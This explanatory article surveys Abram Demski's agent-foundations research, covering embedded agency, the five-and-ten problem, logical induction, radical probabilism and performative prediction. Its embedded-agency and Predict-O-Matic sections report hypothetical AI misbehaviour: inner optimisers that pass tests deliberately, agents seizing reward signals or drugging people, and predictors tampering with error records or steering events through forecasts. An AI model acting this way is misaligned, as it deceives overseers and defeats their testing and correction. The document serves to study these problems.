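# Abram Demski on embedded agency, logical uncertainty and the foundations of rational agents

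## Agents that are part of the world they act in

Abram Demski researches agent foundations, the study of what belief, choice and trust are for anything that pursues goals, whether a person or a machine. He worked for years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and later became independent. Much of his work starts from the objection that the standard theory of rational agents describes an agent outside the world it is trying to change, whereas every real agent is part of that world.

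The standard theory has a rule for belief and a rule for choice. The rule for belief is Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the probability the agent gave to a hypothesis $h$ before seeing the evidence $e$ (the prior), $P(e \mid h)$ is the probability of that evidence if $h$ is true, and $P(h \mid e)$ is the probability the agent should give $h$ afterwards (the posterior). The rule for choice is to maximise expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an action $a$ is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

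$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and dark clouds come before 90% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. An agent that sees dark clouds should raise its probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. Suppose also that carrying an umbrella has a utility of −1, whether or not it rains, and getting wet has a utility of −4. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected utility of −0.8 before the agent sees the clouds and about −1.7 afterwards, so seeing them should change its decision from leaving the umbrella to carrying it.

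Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, takes this picture about as far as it will go. At step $k$ of a run that ends at step $m$, AIXI picks its action by

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum runs over every computer program $q$ that would turn the agent's actions into the given observations $o$ and rewards $r$. ($U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$, not a utility.) A program of length $\ell(q)$ gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. These weights serve as the prior, and dropping the programs that disagree with past observations has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule. The rest of the formula finds the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming the agent will keep choosing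 well. AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could run, and no computer could run AIXI, so AIXI cannot occur in any of the worlds it considers.

Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then a colleague at MIRI, call such agents dualistic. Their main critique of the model is *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), which they first released as a series with a hand-drawn version. A lightly rewritten paper (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) followed early the next year, and they enlarged every version in August 2020. *Embedded Agency* opens with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can think about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything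 else. Demski and Garrabrant derive four research problems from these facts and warn that the four are closely connected.

### Decision theory, and how an agent can prove that $10 is worse than $5

Alexei's game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he chooses well by finding the input with the best output. Emmy has no such function to search. Her action is part of the world, and she will take only one of her options, so it is unclear what "the outcome if she did otherwise" refers to. The formula for expected utility needs $P(o \mid a)$ for every action, including those she rejects. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take action $a$, then $P(o \mid a)$ is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

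The five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant take from earlier MIRI work, shows a failure worse than an undefined number. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The agent and its world are both short programs with access to each other's source code. The world pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5 I get $x$, and if I take $10 I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe because one would not expect such a proof to exist.

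It does exist, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true". Then, by Löb's theorem, the system can prove P itself. The system can therefore prove such a statement about P only if it can already prove P. Now let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10 it gets $0".

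1. Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search will find it.
2. In that proof $x$ is 5 and $y$ is 0, so the agent takes the $5.
3. P is then true. The agent took $5 and got $5, which settles the first half. The second half begins "if the agent takes $10", which is false, and in logic an if-statement with a false first part counts as true whatever comes after it.
4. So a proof of P would make P true. The argument up to here used only the two source codes, and the agent's own proof system can reproduce it.
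5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, but P is true only because the agent takes the $5, and P does not show what the agent would have received by taking the $10. Thinking longer does not help, since an agent that stopped its search early would have fallen back on the default and taken the $10.

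Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly with this rule, under which a proof can only push the agent towards the $5. An agent that looks for any proof about the payoffs, shortest first, does take the $10 here. But if the world-program is replaced by one that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the ordinary proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does. Giving the agent some doubt about its own action does not reliably fix the problem. Their example is an agent that always goes left because it believes that only a cosmic ray in its circuits could make it go right, in which case it would also be insane. This agent has a well-defined expectation about going right, but the expectation is unreasonable.

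Forcing the agent to try each action at random now and then works better, but it can also mislead the agent about what would happen if it took an action habitually. For example, someone applying to be a security guard may find that a rare, unpredictable theft goes unpunished, but an interviewer who is good at reading people would never hire an applicant disposed to steal.

This is not a prediction that AI systems will take the $5. People asked to imagine taking the $5 may think something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind", and they still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant allow that there may be no correct answers about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and that agents may simply invent them. But they point out that people and animals do something when they weigh options, and that nobody can yet specify it for an agent that knows its own code.

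### World-models, delegation and subsystems

The second problem, embedded world-models, concerns belief. Bayes' rule guarantees that if an agent gives a hypothesis a prior of 1 in 1,000, the agent's total log loss over any run of predictions will exceed that hypothesis's by at most the logarithm of 1,000, about 10 bits. This holds even if none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Many stronger guarantees require one of them to be true, a condition called realizability, and an agent smaller than its world cannot assume this.

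A Bayesian agent may never settle on a belief if all its hypotheses are false. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only the hypotheses that heads comes up 1/3 of the time and that it comes up 2/3 of the time. Each toss doubles or halves the odds between them, so the agent swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate a difficulty separate from the world's size with a mapmaker who must chart a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road differently from what it shows. No accurate map is possible, because the map is part of the world it depicts. A Bayesian agent is also assumed to know every consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. Logical induction is an attempt to do without that assumption.

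The third problem, robust delegation, arises because Emmy, unlike Alexei, can change. She can learn, rewrite herself or build a successor, and she wants the more capable result to keep serving her goals. (The corresponding property for self-modifying agents is called tiling.) She cannot check this by predicting in detail what the result will do, since if she could, she would not need it. She also has to say what her goals are. Goodhart's law makes this difficult, because a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. Picking basketball players by height alone gives somewhat disappointing results, because height and skill are only loosely correlated. Carrying an umbrella to make it rain fails altogether, because rain causes people to carry umbrellas and not the other way round. Hard optimisation can also reach extreme cases where the old correlation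 no longer holds, and an adversary can game the measure.

A reward signal is a measure of this kind, and an agent that maximises it has a reason to seize the button that sends it. Demski and Garrabrant are more hopeful about a design by Daniel Dewey (2011), in which the agent judges plans by running their expected outcomes through its utility function. A plan to tamper with the function then scores badly. The agent still has to learn what people want, and it might prefer to change what they want, for example by giving them a drug that makes them want only the drug.

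The fourth problem is subsystem alignment. Alexei can treat himself as indivisible, but Emmy is made of parts that may work against each other. The worst case comes from searching a large space of programs for one that does well, which people often do when they do not know how to solve a problem. Machine learning works this way. The program selected may itself be an optimiser whose objective only correlated with the intended one during the search. It may even do well deliberately, so that it survives testing.

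Suppose such a program should only ever print 1, and a single 0 is a catastrophe. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before their first 0. The longest such delay, which is how long one would have to watch a program to trust it, grows with program length faster than any computable function. Averaging over all programs of a given length does not make the waiting time computable. This result concerns arbitrary code that nobody can read, so it has little bearing on testing programs whose workings people partly understand. It is still a strong argument against relying on observation alone.

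### A predictor inside its world

Demski's October 2019 short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", part of the *Partial Agency* sequence of posts, shows how several of these problems can arise in one device. A company is building a machine that will answer any question about the future. Its makers think of it as an impartial observer, but people will act on its forecasts. For example, if it forecasts a rise in stocks, investors will buy, and stocks will rise. The machine is therefore an embedded agent, even if nobody intended it to be an agent.

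One worry in the story is that several forecasts may each come true if announced, so something has to determine which one the public hears. Suppose, in an example that is not Demski's, that an event has a 0.3 chance of happening if the published forecast is below 0.5, and a 0.95 chance otherwise. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.95 are then both accurate. But the expected squared error of an accurate forecast $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 for the first and 0.0475 for the second. A process that selects forecasters for low error can therefore favour the one whose forecast makes the event nearly certain, even if the event is a war. This can happen without anyone lying and without any part of the machine having goals.

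The other worry does need parts with aims of their own. Inside a large predictor, many candidate ways of predicting compete for influence, rather like traders in a prediction market. A trader profits by foreseeing what the others miss, and one way to foresee an event is to cause it. A subsystem that can influence the world could gain credit by causing surprises that only it had forecast. Such a subsystem makes the world harder for the others to predict, whereas selection among self-fulfilling forecasts tends to make it easier.

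### Does training for accuracy teach steering?

A natural objection is that a predictor trained to match data has no reason to learn any of this. Demski had argued this himself in *Partial Agency* (2019), the first post in the sequence. He uses "partial agency" to mean optimising through some channels of influence while ignoring others. His best example is belief. When a learner's beliefs disagree with reality, we want it to change its beliefs rather than change reality to fit them.

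Demski argues that ordinary training produces this one-way behaviour more or less by default. Suppose a slightly worse answer to one question would make the next question much easier. After the first question, training weakens whatever inside the network produced the worse answer. After the second, it strengthens everything that helped to produce the easy answer, including patterns that did nothing to make the question easier, which he likens to parasites. The manipulative pattern takes all of the weakening but gets only part of the strengthening, so it tends to die out. Reinforcement learning is different, because it credits an action with rewards that arrive later.

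Demski labelled the post as very rough intuitions, and the comments exposed some limits. One commenter traced the effect to the assumption that training examples are independent. Demski replied that Solomonoff induction, the idealised Bayesian predictor behind AIXI, makes no such assumption and behaves the same way, because a hypothesis gains weight for predicting well whether or not it did the steering. Wei Dai raised a harder case, a capable model that tampers with the computer's record of its own error on the *current* question. Demski agreed that short-sightedness does not rule this out. He also said that the argument does not count directly against inner optimisers, and that it holds only while the training rules stay intact.

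Another gap is that the parasite argument is about one answer affecting later questions, whereas in the parable a forecast changes the outcome that decides its own score. Machine-learning researchers call such forecasts performative, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the concept to work by Perdomo and colleagues. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied a forecaster who knows about this influence and wants the best expected score. They used scoring rules that make honesty the best policy when forecasts have no influence. When forecasts do have influence, every such rule has cases in which exactly one forecast would be accurate but a different one scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never accurate.

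Their example is a newspaper's forecast of a bank run. When the paper gives the run a probability $p$, its actual probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

so the accurate forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Working out the expected squared error from this formula gives an unpleasant answer. The accurate forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 tie at 0.09. The lowest error of all, 0.054, goes to announcing that the run is certain, after which its real chance is 94.6%. A forecaster who cared only about the score would cause a probable bank run and overstate it as well.

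But Oesterheld and colleagues also found that several training procedures lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts, including repeatedly refitting the forecaster to the outcomes its last forecast produced. Each refit treats those outcomes as given, much as in Demski's account. The objection therefore seems half right, since such training does not select for the more predictable world but still ends at a self-fulfilling forecast.

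The first forecast determines where the process ends up. In the bank example, a first forecast between 0.1 and 0.6 drifts down to 0.1, and one between 0.6 and 0.9 drifts up to 0.9.

People can make an AI's predictions more accurate by adapting to them, even when the AI doesn't adapt to people. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI made predictions about them. When the AI always predicted two boxes, participants adapted and its accuracy rose significantly. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. The effect therefore depended on the prediction, and an observer who saw only the rising accuracy could mistake it for skill.

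Several proposals try to keep a predictor useful without letting it steer events. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post written in response to the parable, suggests asking for forecasts on the condition that everyone ignores them. It adds that two predictors with no knowledge of themselves could drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts by reading each other's output. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes answering with a set of values whenever a single value would involve a choice. In the invented example above, an even-handed answer would have to include both 0.3 and 0.95. The machine would then no longer choose which future to bring about, though its answer would still influence readers.

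Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, go further and turn the objection into a design. They would train a predictor on a fixed body of data, so that the effects of its deployed forecasts never feed back into training. They prove that training is then unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous predictors are. They argue that such predictors are rare because one would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that coordination. Their argument is much more careful than Demski's sketch, and it is relevant to both worries in the parable. The rarity assumption is its weak point, since the concern about search in *Embedded Agency* was that a rich enough space contains optimisers that look good on every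 test. The proof also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse an honest predictor.

### Why Demski and Garrabrant study these problems

In their closing remarks, Demski and Garrabrant argue that the four problems matter because the basic concepts people use to think about agency stop working once the agent is inside the world. They expect developers who build powerful optimisers with those concepts to be in a bad position to understand what they have built, and they doubt that the confusion will clear up by itself as systems become more capable. They do not expect a future system to fail because it is "bad at counterfactuals", and they do not directly link most of the problems to particular accidents.

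They also present the work as curiosity about a central mystery, and say it relates to other alignment research as science does to engineering. In a comment on the first instalment, *Embedded Agents*, Garrabrant said the series mostly repackaged problems that MIRI had earlier listed as useful to understand about aligning AI, and added that such research is more likely to help if advanced AI takes a long time to arrive.

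## Belief when reasoning takes time

The usual argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability uses betting. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a bet that pays one dollar if a statement is true, at a price equal to the probability it gives that statement. It gives a football team a 0.3 chance of winning its next match and a 0.3 chance of drawing, but only a 0.5 chance of doing one or the other. A bookie can sell the agent the first two bets for 60 cents and buy the third from it for 50 cents. The payouts cancel whatever happens in the match, so the agent loses 10 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general form, in which the bookie reverses every bet if the third price is more than the first two combined.

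The Dutch book argument is convincing only if the bookie knows no more than the agent, because losing to a bookie with inside information doesn't make someone irrational. Demski objects that "knows no more than the agent" has no clear meaning when some inferences are possible but hard.

The $10^{100}$th binary digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, but computing it is probably out of reach. An agent might sensibly give a probability of 0.5 to the digit being 1. A bookie who had computed the digit could then sell the agent a bet that loses in every logically possible world. This is a Dutch book by the textbook definition, but it also looks like inside information. The laws of probability count this as a Dutch book because, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016), they require an agent to be at least as sure of any true statement about a digit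 of pi as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

This is the problem of logical uncertainty, which Demski now prefers to call computational uncertainty. He proposes to stop separating the two kinds of bookie. An agent should learn to avoid logical mistakes the way it learns that the sun rises every morning, and a good theory should limit how much the agent can lose before it learns. One reader objected that an agent who could bet better with more computing power still has good reason to use probabilities when it lacks that power. Demski agreed, if "probabilities" means numbers for degrees of belief. But obeying the exact laws of probability also takes computing power, so a limited agent can at best avoid the Dutch books that are easy to find.

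### Prices on sentences

Demski had worked on this problem for years before logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues credit a 2012 paper of his for their framework, which assigns probabilities directly to sentences of logic. They also cite a 2013 proof by Sawin and Demski that no computable process can even approach beliefs that meet three conditions together. The beliefs must be consistent in a weak sense, never be certain without proof, and grow increasingly sure of a universal claim ("every number has this property") as all its instances check out.

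In *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments*, an early forum post, Demski considered a bookie who is as logically ignorant as the agent. Both rely on a program that searches for contradictions for a limited time. If the program has found that A and B cannot both be true, the agent's probability for "A or B" must equal the sum of its probabilities for A and B. Otherwise, the agent may violate this rule. Demski could not show that any set of beliefs met all his conditions. He also noted that a bet on an open conjecture might never pay out, which weakens the rule to $P(A) + P(B) \le P(A \text{ or } B)$.

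Logical induction limits the bookie's computing time instead. Garrabrant developed it with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor; Demski was not a coauthor. A logical inductor publishes prices every day for shares in sentences. A share is worth one dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so its price serves as a probability. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders buy and sell at the published prices, and each must compute its orders for day $n$ in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$.

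Let $T_i$ be what a trader buys and sells on day $i$, including the cash it pays or receives. Let $W$ be any way of marking sentences true or false that fits the theorems proved by day $n$. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

$$\{\,W(T_1 + \dots + T_n) : n \ge 1\,\}$$

taken over all such $W$, has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks only a fixed amount and its possible winnings grow forever. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader can do this.

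For example, if the price of "the $n$th decimal digit of pi is a 7" stayed near 15 cents for large $n$, a trader could sell a few shares, wait for the theorem prover to settle the digit, and repeat. It would gain about 5 cents a share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, provided that no quick method predicts the digits better than chance.

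Other properties follow in a similar way. Prices converge, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. Prices can also reflect facts before the theorem prover has proved them. For example, if a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, the prices come to reflect this, often long before anyone could run the program on the relevant inputs. A logical inductor also learns to give more weight to its future prices than to its present ones.

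Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. For any single trader, there are prices at which it would make no trades. Their algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more each day, and sets prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so the prices on any particular day may be absurd. The algorithm also has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about. It cannot always become certain of a universal claim whose instances all hold, because of the limit Sawin and Demski proved. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that logical induction puts no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation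 a given task needs.

### Changing one's mind without Bayes' rule

Demski has since worked on interpreting this result. In a June 2020 talk, he said he wished everyone on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, had learned from logical induction that Bayes' rule is not the only rational way to change a belief. He explains this through the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who reached nearly the same view, called radical probabilism, without considering computation.

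Bayes' rule can describe how an agent's probabilities fit together at one moment, and Dutch book arguments support this use well. It can also be an instruction for changing beliefs, under which an agent that observes $e$ should adopt its old $P(h \mid e)$ as its new probability for $h$. According to Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020), this second use assumes that all changes of belief come from observations, that the agent becomes certain of whatever it observes, and that its probabilities conditional on the observation stay the same. Jeffrey called the last assumption rigidity.

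There is a Dutch book argument for the instruction too, but it requires a bookie who knows in advance how the agent will react to each observation. If the agent does not know this itself, the bookie again has inside information. Demski's example is a convincing proof that P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If he saw such a proof, he would not know what to believe until he had thought it over. A bookie who already knew how he would react could take his money, but losing it would not make Demski irrational.

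An agent that does have a plan for reacting is more constrained. If it will be certain of what it has observed, it should follow Bayes' rule. If it will only become more confident, it should make a Jeffrey update, which averages the two possible Bayesian answers. For example, suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 if the pavement is wet and 0.1 if it is dry, and gives a probability of 0.3 to its being wet. Their probability of rain is

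$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$$

A quick glance through a dirty window raises their probability of a wet pavement to 0.7. The new probability of rain is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59$$

This calculation needs rigidity, meaning that the 0.8 and the 0.1 must stay fixed. Suppose the glance also revealed a neighbour holding a hose, and the chance of rain given a wet pavement fell from 0.8 to 0.3. The answer would then be 0.24, so rain would have become less likely even though a wet pavement had become more likely. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues independently of Demski that rigidity should not hold in cases like this, where someone learns that a statement is true and also changes their mind about what makes it true.

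Jeffrey updates are awkward because their order matters. Moving a belief to 60% is a bigger step from 30% than from 50%, and an earlier update may have changed the starting point. Demski recommends an equivalent method, virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl championed. Virtual evidence multiplies the odds by a factor instead of setting a target probability. The glance took the odds of a wet pavement from 3:7 to 7:3, a factor of about 5.4, and multiplying by 5.4 has the same effect at any point in a sequence of updates.

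The method also makes it easy to combine advice. In Demski's example, someone starts with odds of 3:1 that an ancient object was made on Earth rather than by aliens. A metallurgist's tests favour Earth by 4:1, and an anthropologist's reading of the style favours aliens by 2:1. If the two judgements are independent, the new odds are 6:1 for Earth, and neither expert has to describe their evidence.

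An agent without a plan may make almost any single change of belief, though it cannot raise a probability from zero. But Dutch books still constrain how its beliefs move over time. If its probability for some statement keeps falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a bookie can repeatedly buy a bet on the statement at the low price and sell it back at the high one. The agent's beliefs must therefore settle down eventually, but those of the Bayesian learner in the fair-coin example never do. When a reader asked how the bookie could know that the swings would continue, Demski conceded that this argument works for logical induction, where a trader may take risks, and that other versions of radical probabilism need a different proof.

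The most important constraint is that an agent's present belief must equal what it expects its future belief to be:

$$P_n(X) = E_n[P_m(X)] \quad \text{for } m > n$$

Suppose an agent assigns X a probability of 0.6 today but expects to assign it 0.5 on average next week. A bookie sells the agent a bet for 60 cents that pays $1 if X is true. The bookie also pays the agent 50 cents for a certificate that will pay, in dollars, whatever probability the agent assigns to X next week. Next week, the bookie uses the certificate's payout to buy back the bet at the agent's new price and keeps 10 cents.

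The glance at the pavement can satisfy this condition. Suppose that, before looking, the person saw a one-third chance that their probability of a wet pavement would become 0.7 and a two-thirds chance that it would become 0.1. The weighted average is 0.3, and the matching probabilities of rain, 0.59 and 0.17, average to 0.31, as the condition requires. The condition allows large changes in either direction, but if a belief is likely to rise a little, it must have a smaller chance of falling a lot.

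These rules can only be used to criticize patterns of belief change, so they cannot show that any one surprising change was foolish. Demski replies that a radical probabilist trusts a process of careful thought, not simply whatever they come to believe next, and so would refuse a pill that scrambled their beliefs. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, he admitted that it doesn't and is his own interpretation of them. He also admits that Jeffrey leaves open where changes of belief should come from (logical induction is one detailed answer) and that he himself has no new practical tools to replace Bayes' rule.

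### The Bayesian Tyrant

Two days after *Radical Probabilism*, Demski published a parable with the same message, *The Bayesian Tyrant* (2020). A king sets up a betting market to help him govern, and it works well. Then a man known as the Fool annoys him by making money without bringing in any outside information. The Fool first exploits differences between the market's odds and those at a tavern. Later he keeps records of how often the market is right, and finds that events it prices at 90% happen only 85% of the time.

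To make the market more rational, the king requires every trader to register a prior and change it only by Bayes' rule. Most traders leave because the calculations are too much work. The Fool stays and keeps winning. His registered beliefs depend on numbers that a secretive group pins to a tree, and the group turns out to be gamblers whom the new law drove away. When the king arrests them, they overthrow him.

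A neighbouring king explains why the law was a mistake. If Bayes' rule were the best method, the traders who used it would have ended up with the money anyway, so a law was needed only if it wasn't. Demski also makes the point more exactly. An agent can use Bayes' rule to shift weight between hypotheses while each hypothesis changes its own predictions in some other way, for example because it has had longer to compute. He sees no reason to expect the hypotheses that obey Bayes' rule to end up with the most weight. The parable illustrates this claim more than it supports it, since paperwork and mass arrests would ruin a market whatever the law required. Demski says the paperwork stands for the computing time an AI would need to keep its beliefs perfectly consistent.

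In a 2025 post about what he calls judgements, Demski extended the market picture. A Bayesian treats predictions and evidence as different kinds of thing, since the agent makes predictions and the world supplies evidence. In a betting market, the evidence comes from a judge who declares that X is true and pays a dollar for every share in X. A trader with unlimited money who offered a dollar for every share would have the same effect, so Demski concludes that the judge is an extreme kind of trader. A less extreme one might refuse to let the price fall below 5 cents, or might run out of money.

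Demski uses "judgement" for anything that can be both a prediction and evidence. A trader's purchase is a prediction, because it gains or loses when later prices move. It is also evidence, because it changes the price by which everyone else's earlier bets are measured. The post therefore adds an account of where uncertain evidence comes from and how it can turn out to be wrong. A philosophical intuition, for example, can count against a theory and later lose credit because it conflicts with stronger intuitions.

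Demski thinks this matters for training AI on questions where human feedback is about as fallible as the AI's own reasoning. The post leaves some technical questions open, including which traders could safely have unlimited money. A theorem prover could, because it never retracts a conclusion, but two traders with unlimited money might disagree.

### Can a Bayesian redescribe every change?

A Bayesian can reply that none of this requires giving up Bayes' rule. One can also assign probabilities to events such as "my eyes sent this signal" or "an hour's thought led me to this conclusion". Every change of belief then comes from becoming certain of some event. In the rain example, that event is the glance. If the glance is about 5.4 times as likely when the pavement is wet as when it is dry, and carries no other information about rain, Bayes' rule also gives 0.59.

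Demski accepts that any change in belief that doesn't raise a probability from zero can be written as a Bayesian update. But he objects that in the hard cases Bayes' rule doesn't produce the new belief. A logical inductor finds its new prices by balancing the orders of all its traders, and more than one set of prices may balance. The inductor has no earlier estimate of how likely that result was under each hypothesis. One can work out suitable likelihoods only afterwards, from the new prices. The Fool obeyed the king's law in much the same way, by applying Bayes' rule to the numbers on the tree after the gamblers had done the thinking.

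The larger set of events also has to describe the agent's eyes, nerves and reasoning, which makes realizability even harder to assume. Calculations are a further difficulty because the output of a calculation follows from the program that runs it. An agent with perfectly consistent beliefs about the program would already know the output and have nothing to learn by running it.

The reader who argued hardest for the Bayesian position eventually conceded the logical examples but not the ones about perception. That seems about right, since the extra event is easy to write down for a pavement seen through a dirty window, and Bayes' rule is useful there. Demski said in the same exchange that such examples were only illustrations, and that he did not know how to motivate the view except through logical uncertainty. He has not given up on Bayesian methods, and later used a Bayesian form of logical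 induction as a basis for work on tiling.

### From beliefs to decisions

Logical induction is a theory of belief, and it is hard to turn into a theory of choice. An agent that maximised expected utility using a logical inductor's prices would need sensible beliefs about actions it never takes, which is the difficulty behind the five-and-ten problem. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this difficulty by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives.

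Their agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions. The first is that its estimates $\alpha_t$ are not too high on average in the long run:

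$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha_t - r_t) \le 0 \quad \text{in the limit as } T \to \infty$$

The second condition, coverage, applies to any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the hypothesis has failed in tests, which means following its recommendation on some set of occasions $M$ and comparing the rewards with the promises $h_t$. The record

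$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

Consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a payment equal to a distant binary digit of pi, with a new digit each time. Under standard theory, the agent should compute the digit, but it may be unable to. The hypothesis "take the sure payment" predicts a payment of 0.6 and is always right, so the agent cannot reject it forever and must eventually estimate that it will earn at least 0.6. Since the agent must not overestimate, it also has to earn at least 0.6 on average. The digits average only 0.5, so if it cannot predict them, it must almost always take the sure payment. If the sure payment were 0.4, the hypothesis "bet on the digit", with a predicted payment slightly under 0.5, would lead the agent to bet on the digit instead.

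Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Before each decision, the hypotheses bid by promising a reward, and none may promise more money than it has. The highest bidder controls the decision, pays what it promised, and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. These allowances add up without limit over time, so a failed hypothesis can always bid again. But the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, so on average the agent loses less and less reward by testing hypotheses.

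The theory also handles a decision problem that has no consistent solution for an agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew what it would choose would always want to choose the other option. The inductive agent instead learns that the first option reliably gives 0.5 and that the second gives 0 whenever the agent chooses it, so it settles on the first.

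When two of these agents play each other, they can learn to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. But the same theorem also allows play to settle arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives both players more than they could guarantee alone, so it gives little idea of what two particular agents will do.

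The theory shares some of logical induction's limits. The agent behaves well only in the long run, and it must use slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. It also aims only for the reward from the current decision and ignores effects on later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could make the agent's estimates fit together as a logical inductor's prices do.

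## Choosing actions or choosing policies

Learning from past rewards does not settle what an agent should do when its reward depends on a prediction of its own choice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor that is right 99% of the time offers someone an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box. The predictor put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected them to take both.

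An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected utility. It calculates this with the ordinary conditional probability $P(o \mid a)$. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it is full, so that choice is worth $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for taking both. An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. It replaces $P(o \mid a)$ with $P(o \mid do(a))$, the probability of $o$ if something outside the situation forced the action to be $a$. The choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and expects to get $1,000 more than it would from the closed box alone.

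Under either theory, the agent updates on everything it has observed and then compares actions. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before making its current observation. An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, because a policy can specify a different action for each observation, but it compares policies using the probabilities it started with.

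### Counterfactual mugging

A puzzle that Vladimir Nesov published in 2009, counterfactual mugging, separates UDT from the other two theories. In the version that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives it $100 if so. A policy of paying is therefore worth

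$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = 45$$

dollars on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But an agent that has seen the coin land heads only loses $10 by paying. CDT and EDT agents refuse, and a UDT agent pays.

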